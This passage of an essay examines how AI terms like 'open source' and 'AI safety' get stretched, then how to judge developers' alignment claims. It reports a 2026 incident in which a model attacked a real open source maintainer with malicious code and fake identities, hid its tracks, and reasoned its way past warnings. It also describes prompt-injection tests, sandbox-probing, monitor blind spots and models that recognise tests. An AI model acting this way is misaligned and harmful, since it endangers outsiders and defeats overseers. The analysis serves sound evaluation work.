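| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 (xAI, 2025) | Open source | xAI's own, with a ban on training most other models |
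| M2.7 (MiniMax, 2026) | Open source | MiniMax's own, with a ban on unauthorised business use |

Only OpenAI used the narrower term, although its licence was one of the two that the OSI had approved. Meta, xAI and MiniMax all wrote restrictive licences and called the result open source. Six releases are too few to prove a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a company with restrictive terms needs a flattering name more. OpenAI did not drop the old term entirely, since the name of its release includes "oss", the usual abbreviation for open source software.

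Meta does not seem to have lost many users by keeping the term "open source". Rudraraju argues against Meta's use of it in *The Open Source AI Lie* but admits that Llama's billion downloads kept complicating the argument. Meta would not have lost any legal advantage by switching to another term. The EU's exemption for open source models depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, so a developer whose model qualifies can advertise it as "open weights" and keep the exemption, though it gives up the reputation that comes with "open source".

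The Open Source Initiative (OSI) now uses both "open-weight" and "open source". In September 2026 it sorted models into closed, open-weight and open source, and agreed with the dozens of businesses that had publicly supported open weights. It said open-weight models give users some of the four freedoms to a limited degree. Using both terms lets the OSI credit a company for releasing weights without calling its model open source, and gives journalists a correct term for models they might otherwise mislabel as open source.

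The OSI wrote that anyone with an open-weight model can run it locally and pay only for electricity and hardware, but a business that did this with M2.7 would break MiniMax's licence. The term "open weights" describes which files users can download, but users still have to read the licence to learn what they may do with those files.

Some critics think even the narrower term "open-weight" is too generous. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, complains that it "piggybacks onto all the great press that open-source has" while offering few of the same advantages. His objection is to the word "open", so a term such as "downloadable model" would avoid it, though few companies would choose that term for an announcement.

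### New names for preventing extinction

By about 2020, "AI safety" covered topics as different as self-driving cars and chatbot politeness, and people who feared human extinction wanted a separate term for their concern. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, and David Krueger put "human existential safety" in the title of a 2020 research agenda. Existential risks include extinction and outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Krueger now makes a point of saying he works on existential safety, because he thinks "AI safety" became diluted as it went mainstream.

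The term has spread furthest among non-profits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funds doctoral students in "AI existential safety" and grades AI companies on it separately. In its July 2025 comparison, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got better than a D for existential safety, which the overall grades alone would not have shown.

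"Existential safety" has drawbacks too. In online discussions of the term, alignment researchers noted that people tend to shorten it to "AI safety", which brings back the old confusion. Existential safety is also a very weak guarantee for anyone buying a product, because a system that killed thousands of people a year would still meet it if the system could never threaten humanity as a whole.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a blunter alternative, usually credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that began circulating in 2022 as a half-serious joke. Companies are unlikely to use it in advertisements, so its meaning is well protected from being stretched. For the same reason, it has stayed mostly on social media and in newsletters such as Zvi Mowshowitz's, and a civil servant who wanted to fund the work would have to use another term.

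Some people in the field also complained that companies used "alignment" for training chatbots to follow instructions. Paul Christiano had little sympathy. He had told Wei Dai that people who define alignment as whatever makes AI turn out well cannot object that its meaning has drifted when others use it for almost anything. In a later exchange he added that "alignment" had never meant only preventing extinction. He thought people should define the problem they want to work on, instead of defining alignment as whatever matters most and then arguing that their problem qualifies.

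His retort is a fair reply to anyone who holds the very broad definition, but it doesn't justify a company letting customers believe "aligned" covers more than the company tested. He did like "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for one specific problem, an AI that deliberately kills everyone. In his own writing he usually described that problem in a full phrase and kept the short words for particular technical questions. A full phrase makes a poor slogan, but its meaning is harder to stretch than a single word's because the reader can see what it covers.

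Another participant in the researchers' discussion doubted that any word could solve the problem. This person argued that a term for catastrophe would become mainstream only if the ideas behind it did, and that people would weaken its meaning along the way. Even "catastrophic risk" might end up meaning dozens of deaths instead of millions. California's SB 53 sets a threshold close to that, at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The legislators had good reason to choose a low figure, since a law that applied only to the deaths of millions would come too late. But a company's report on "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 may concern something far smaller than the danger the researchers had in mind.

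Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, kept the word "safe" and explained it. When he founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he told Bloomberg that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderating what users post. Listeners can infer from the comparison how serious a harm he has in mind, but not what standard the company's systems would have to meet.

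### The safety institutes change their names

Governments have also been dropping the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, introduced a team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

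Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's original goal, which, as eWeek pointed out, was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Kyle may still have been right about how the staff spent their time. The clearest documented change is that the government narrowed the institute's stated purpose, and Kyle assigned bias and discrimination to other programmes in his department.

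Some reports exaggerated the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute as now dedicated to countering cyber threats, but the official texts also list chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle's statement adds risks "from the models themselves", which many people who fear extinction have in mind when they talk about safety. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, so its work on alignment survived.

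"Security" is also ambiguous in a way that "safety" was not, because it can mean protecting the public from AI or using AI to protect the state. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, and warned that such systems could endanger national security. The announcement describes the partnership as a way to assess risks, so AI Now was inferring a wider purpose, which the new name does not rule out.

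The American institute's remit changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the center to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The center had been set up to study risk, and now it also had to argue against some of the rules meant to reduce that risk. The new list of tasks omitted an earlier one, developing standards to authenticate AI-generated content.

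Much of the testing continued. CAISI stayed within NIST, the government's standards agency, and kept making voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change and described it as keeping the old core mission under a new name. That description is accurate for the testing but leaves out the new diplomatic role.

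The group that links these national bodies also changed its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name lists activities that members can agree on even if they disagree about what counts as safe, but it no longer commits them to making anything safer.

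### "Super Intelligence"

The American centre has since changed its name again, for a different reason. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch's own documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the same wording as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI". NIST has also asked for comments on a draft guide to "Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift", where "uplift" means how much a system adds to what people could do without it.

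Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump's order to US agencies instead gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which includes spam filters. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

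This resembles Stevenson's persuasive definition, because the government applied an impressive word to everything the plainer word already covered. This harms people who need the original sense. In the same week as Giella's report, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which under the order's definition would cover software that recommends films.

Others have refused to switch terms. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use the new term only for models at or near superintelligence, which would preserve the distinction between those models and other AI. Federal agencies use both terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

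Outsiders deciding whether to trust CAISSI's tests can learn more from changes in how the centre is run than from either change of name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, well before the order. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both headlines still called it a center for AI safety, seventeen months after the government had removed "safety" from its name.

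### Does leaving a word surrender it?

Defenders of an old word often argue that adopting a substitute leaves the valued word to the people who stretched it. Whether this happens depends on which developers switch. Suppose 100 models carry the label "open source" and 30 of them meet the standard. If developers relabel 40 of the failing models "open weights", 30 of the remaining 60 meet the standard, and the label's accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. If developers instead give 20 of the passing models a more exclusive label, only 10 of the remaining 80 meet the standard, and accuracy falls to 12.5%.

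Sentry helped "open source" keep its meaning when it stopped using the label for Codecov, and so did Mistral when it switched to "open weight". Ai2's choice of "fully open" for OLMo weakens the label, because OLMo is one of the few models that meet the OSI's definition. The OSI limits the harm by continuing to present OLMo as open source AI. In AI safety, the people who switched to "existential safety" were mostly those with the most demanding idea of safety. The narrower term made their meaning clearer, but it left "AI safety" more to people who use it for milder problems. Those who switched could reduce that loss by presenting existential safety as part of AI safety, not a rival to it.

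A replacement term can also lose its meaning. In 2001 Microsoft, then hostile to open source, began using "shared source" for programs whose code it let selected customers read. It later applied the name to much more generous licences, two of which the OSI approved in 2007. By then "shared source" could mean permission to look at the code or permission to do almost anything with it, so customers had to read the licence to find out which. Something similar happened to "alignment", which researchers chose as a fresh term but soon qualified with words such as "intent" to say which kind they meant.

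"Open weights" should keep its meaning longer, because anyone can check the basic claim by trying to download the file. The term doesn't specify who may download the weights or what they may do with them, so its meaning is most likely to stretch there. If a company released a model only to approved customers and still called its weights open, critics would need a written standard to cite. *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025) reported on one proposal for such a standard, only three months after the OSI published its definition of open source AI.

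## Judging a developer's claim that its model is safe or aligned

Checking whether a model is "safe" or "aligned" takes far more work than checking whether its weights are open, and most of the evidence comes from the company that sells the model. Developers publish this evidence in system cards, long reports on how they tested a model before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is more than 300 pages long. The two are the same model with different protections. Fable 5, the version for general use, has filters that block risky requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which lacks those filters, only to selected partners. Within seven weeks of the card's publication on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a British government test. Readers can compare the launch claims with this detailed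 evidence from outside the company.

### Better than what?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, dated 7 April 2026, says that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, seemed to be the company's "best-aligned model" so far. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 shows "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". The June card also reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack a model that reads it. With updated safeguards, Anthropic found "no successful attacks across all 129 scenarios".

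| Question | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5, June | Browser safeguards, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic praise? | The model | The model without Fable 5's filters | The model plus software that blocks attacks |
| Compared with what? | Anthropic's earlier models | Other developers' models | The same model with older safeguards or none |
| By which test? | Anthropic's alignment assessment | Mainly Petri, an automated audit | Ten attacks in each of 129 browsing scenarios |
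| Who ran it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with attacks by professional testers |
| What would have disproved it? | A better result for an older model | A better result for a competitor's model | One successful attack |
| What does Anthropic admit elsewhere? | Higher risk than from earlier models | Occasional reckless or destructive actions | Customers did not yet have these safeguards |

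The first two claims are rankings, so they set no minimum standard. If every competitor's model misbehaved in 20% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 15%, Mythos 5 would still be "more aligned". In the same card, Anthropic does set a fixed limit for another danger, harmful manipulation. A model reaches the higher of two levels if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and it would then fail even if competitors' models did worse.

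A better-aligned model can still be more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's admission in April that the risk of serious harm from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than earlier ones, and people let it work with less supervision. If a model goes wrong half as often per task but people give it four times as many tasks, it goes wrong twice as often in total.

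Petri, which supports the June ranking, is a tool that Anthropic released in 2025. One AI model acts as an auditor and invents both a situation and the results of the tested model's actions. A model then grades the transcript. This lets a developer test thousands of situations cheaply, but the result depends on which situations the developer chooses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a company called Andon Labs tested Mythos 5 before release, in addition to Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic also had its model Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The resulting review described the draft as fair, in a tone that Anthropic found slightly too warm. A favourable review by the company's own model adds little, but the outside tests are stronger evidence, and Anthropic published some critical findings from them.

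### What a clean test leaves open

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a surprisingly high failure rate. As in the medical chatbot example, a model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 1,000 trials, that is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

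| Trials, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Anthropic's browser test included up to 1,290 attack attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. The highest plausible success rate for an attacker would be about 0.23% if all the attempts were independent, but they probably weren't. Without any safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. If success had been equally likely in every scenario, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 125 of the 129, but they did in only 71. Some scenarios were evidently much easier to attack than others, and ten attempts at a hard scenario provide little more information than a single attempt. Counting scenarios instead of attempts raises the limit to 2.3%.

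Anthropic also built the updated safeguards after seeing attacks succeed in this test, so the safeguards may work better against those attacks than against new ones. The company itself warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

The clean result can also obscure what customers had at launch. Anthropic called Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against prompt injection. On three of the card's four tests of this weakness, the underlying model, Mythos 5, resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, an older generally available model. But in the browser test, with the safeguards then in use, 6.5% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. A company that wanted an assistant to browse the web had reason to keep using Opus 4.8 until the new safeguards arrived.

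How low a rate looks also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic monitored most of its staff's use of Mythos 5 and found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. An AI agent may produce 200 responses in one long task. If each response had a 0.01% chance of getting round a restriction, this would happen at least once in about 2% of such tasks.

This arithmetic holds only if customers use the model in situations like those tested. A developer can't use a thousand failure-free conversations about medicines to estimate how often the model will fail as an agent attempting a difficult hacking exercise with internet access.

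### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI gave seven models an exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, between 25 and 28 July, models in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

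In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind.

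### What the launch documents had said

Anthropic had warned of some of this in June. The system card reports that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had also tested the limits of the isolated environments it ran in, and had sometimes treated an instruction as permission to do more than the person had allowed. In one case it bypassed a network restriction after noting in its reasoning that this might count as evading security controls. A careful reader could have expected Mythos 5 to bend rules to finish a task.

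The card contained much less warning about sustained deception of strangers. Anthropic had found "few examples of even debatably-concerning behavior" among actions the model took entirely on its own initiative. Anthropic had also monitored internal use and found no overtly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception.

This monitoring may have missed cases. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full study of the incident, cites Anthropic's analysis of a separate Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's conduct, because the model's reasoning contained a false justification for it. A low count from such a monitor may partly mean that the model seldom described its actions as violations.

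Anthropic's first public response focused on testing methods and said little about the model itself. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that on 4 August the company called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". In its October assessment, Anthropic examined what the conduct revealed about the model's alignment.

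AISI also ran a larger comparison, because one incident can't refute a ranking of models. It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting after earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
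| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

In June, Anthropic had ranked Mythos 5 ahead of other developers' models and roughly level with Opus 4.8. In AISI's comparison, it did far worse than Opus 4.8 and all three OpenAI models, although both comparisons used a version of Petri. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic's covers many kinds of behaviour and AISI's covers one. The evidence that a model was "more aligned" was closer to an average across behaviours than to a measure of a general trait. A company that wants an agent for security work should give much more weight to AISI's figures.

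Those figures should also be interpreted with caution. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but in its reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than any view that attacking would be wrong. A more skilful model with the same aims might have attempted one. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% is probably too low. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it is hard to say how it would act on the real internet.

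### What the test conditions excuse

AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out how much the models could do. Both choices were common practice. It had not told the models to avoid the public internet or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 would attack a stranger in one of every five ordinary tasks.

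The missing filters are a good defence of Fable 5, whose customers have them, but they do little to defend the June claim, because Anthropic had praised the results of alignment tests it ran on Mythos 5 without them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to its invited partners without Fable 5's filters. The faulty instructions explain only part of the conduct, because the model also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

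A stronger defence is that the model mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and often stated that the maintainer was simulated. If that was an honest mistake, it would be a failure of skill rather than intent alignment, like a well-meant translation that gets a dose wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this defence by replaying the incident in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked the model a direct question in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued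 the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas honest mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

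Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Their evidence makes it much harder to defend the model's behaviour as an honest mistake, though the model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced that behaviour.

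UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". By that definition, the July conduct counts against the model whether or not its reasoning was sincere. A developer that uses "aligned" to mean only good intentions could still dispute that. So before anything goes wrong, the buyer needs to know which meaning the developer uses.

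### Are the newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

Anthropic's later models did much better in AISI's simulations. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the highest plausible rate of attempts is about 1%. But the runs covered only 100 scenarios, three times each, so 3% is a safer upper limit.

The main doubt is that the newer models may have recognised the test, and a larger sample would not remove it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs that it was in an alignment test, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

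Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 3%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, testers will measure 0.5%, although the rate for customers will still be 5%.

Developers can suppress the signals inside a model that correspond to awareness of being tested, then check whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 in June and found no dramatic change. That was useful evidence, but Anthropic limited its conclusion to settings like those in its tests, and July's exercise was a different setting.

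*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, since readers who don't know the direction can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than they would from its scores alone. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 43% figure, because outsiders would have had trouble raising the question without it.

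Outside testing before release also depends on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without first giving it to AISI, which had not happened before. AISI had results by October, but customers who bought the model at launch had to decide without them.

### Grades for companies

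Few buyers have time to read a 300-page card, and some may prefer a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). A panel of experts assigns the grades using public material and information that the companies provide. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the previous edition.

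eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the main results for the nine companies in the summer edition. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both of which received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, and Mistral came last. OpenAI had the best mark for risk assessment, because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

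The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic's first place therefore means it did better than its competitors, not that it kept the promises in its 2023 policy.

eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. An overall grade also has the weakness of a total openness score, since good marks for publishing documents can make up for poor ones on preventing catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so low grades help its case, although the panel and not the institute's staff awards them. A buyer will learn more from the separate marks for each category than from the average.

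The institute published the index in early July, about three weeks before AISI discovered what Mythos 5 had done. The company with the highest grade made the model that did worst in AISI's later comparison. These results are compatible because the index rewards companies for disclosing information and cooperating with outside testers. Both practices also make it more likely that someone will discover and report a model's failures. A developer that published nothing and allowed no outside testing would get a poor grade but might have no incidents on record.
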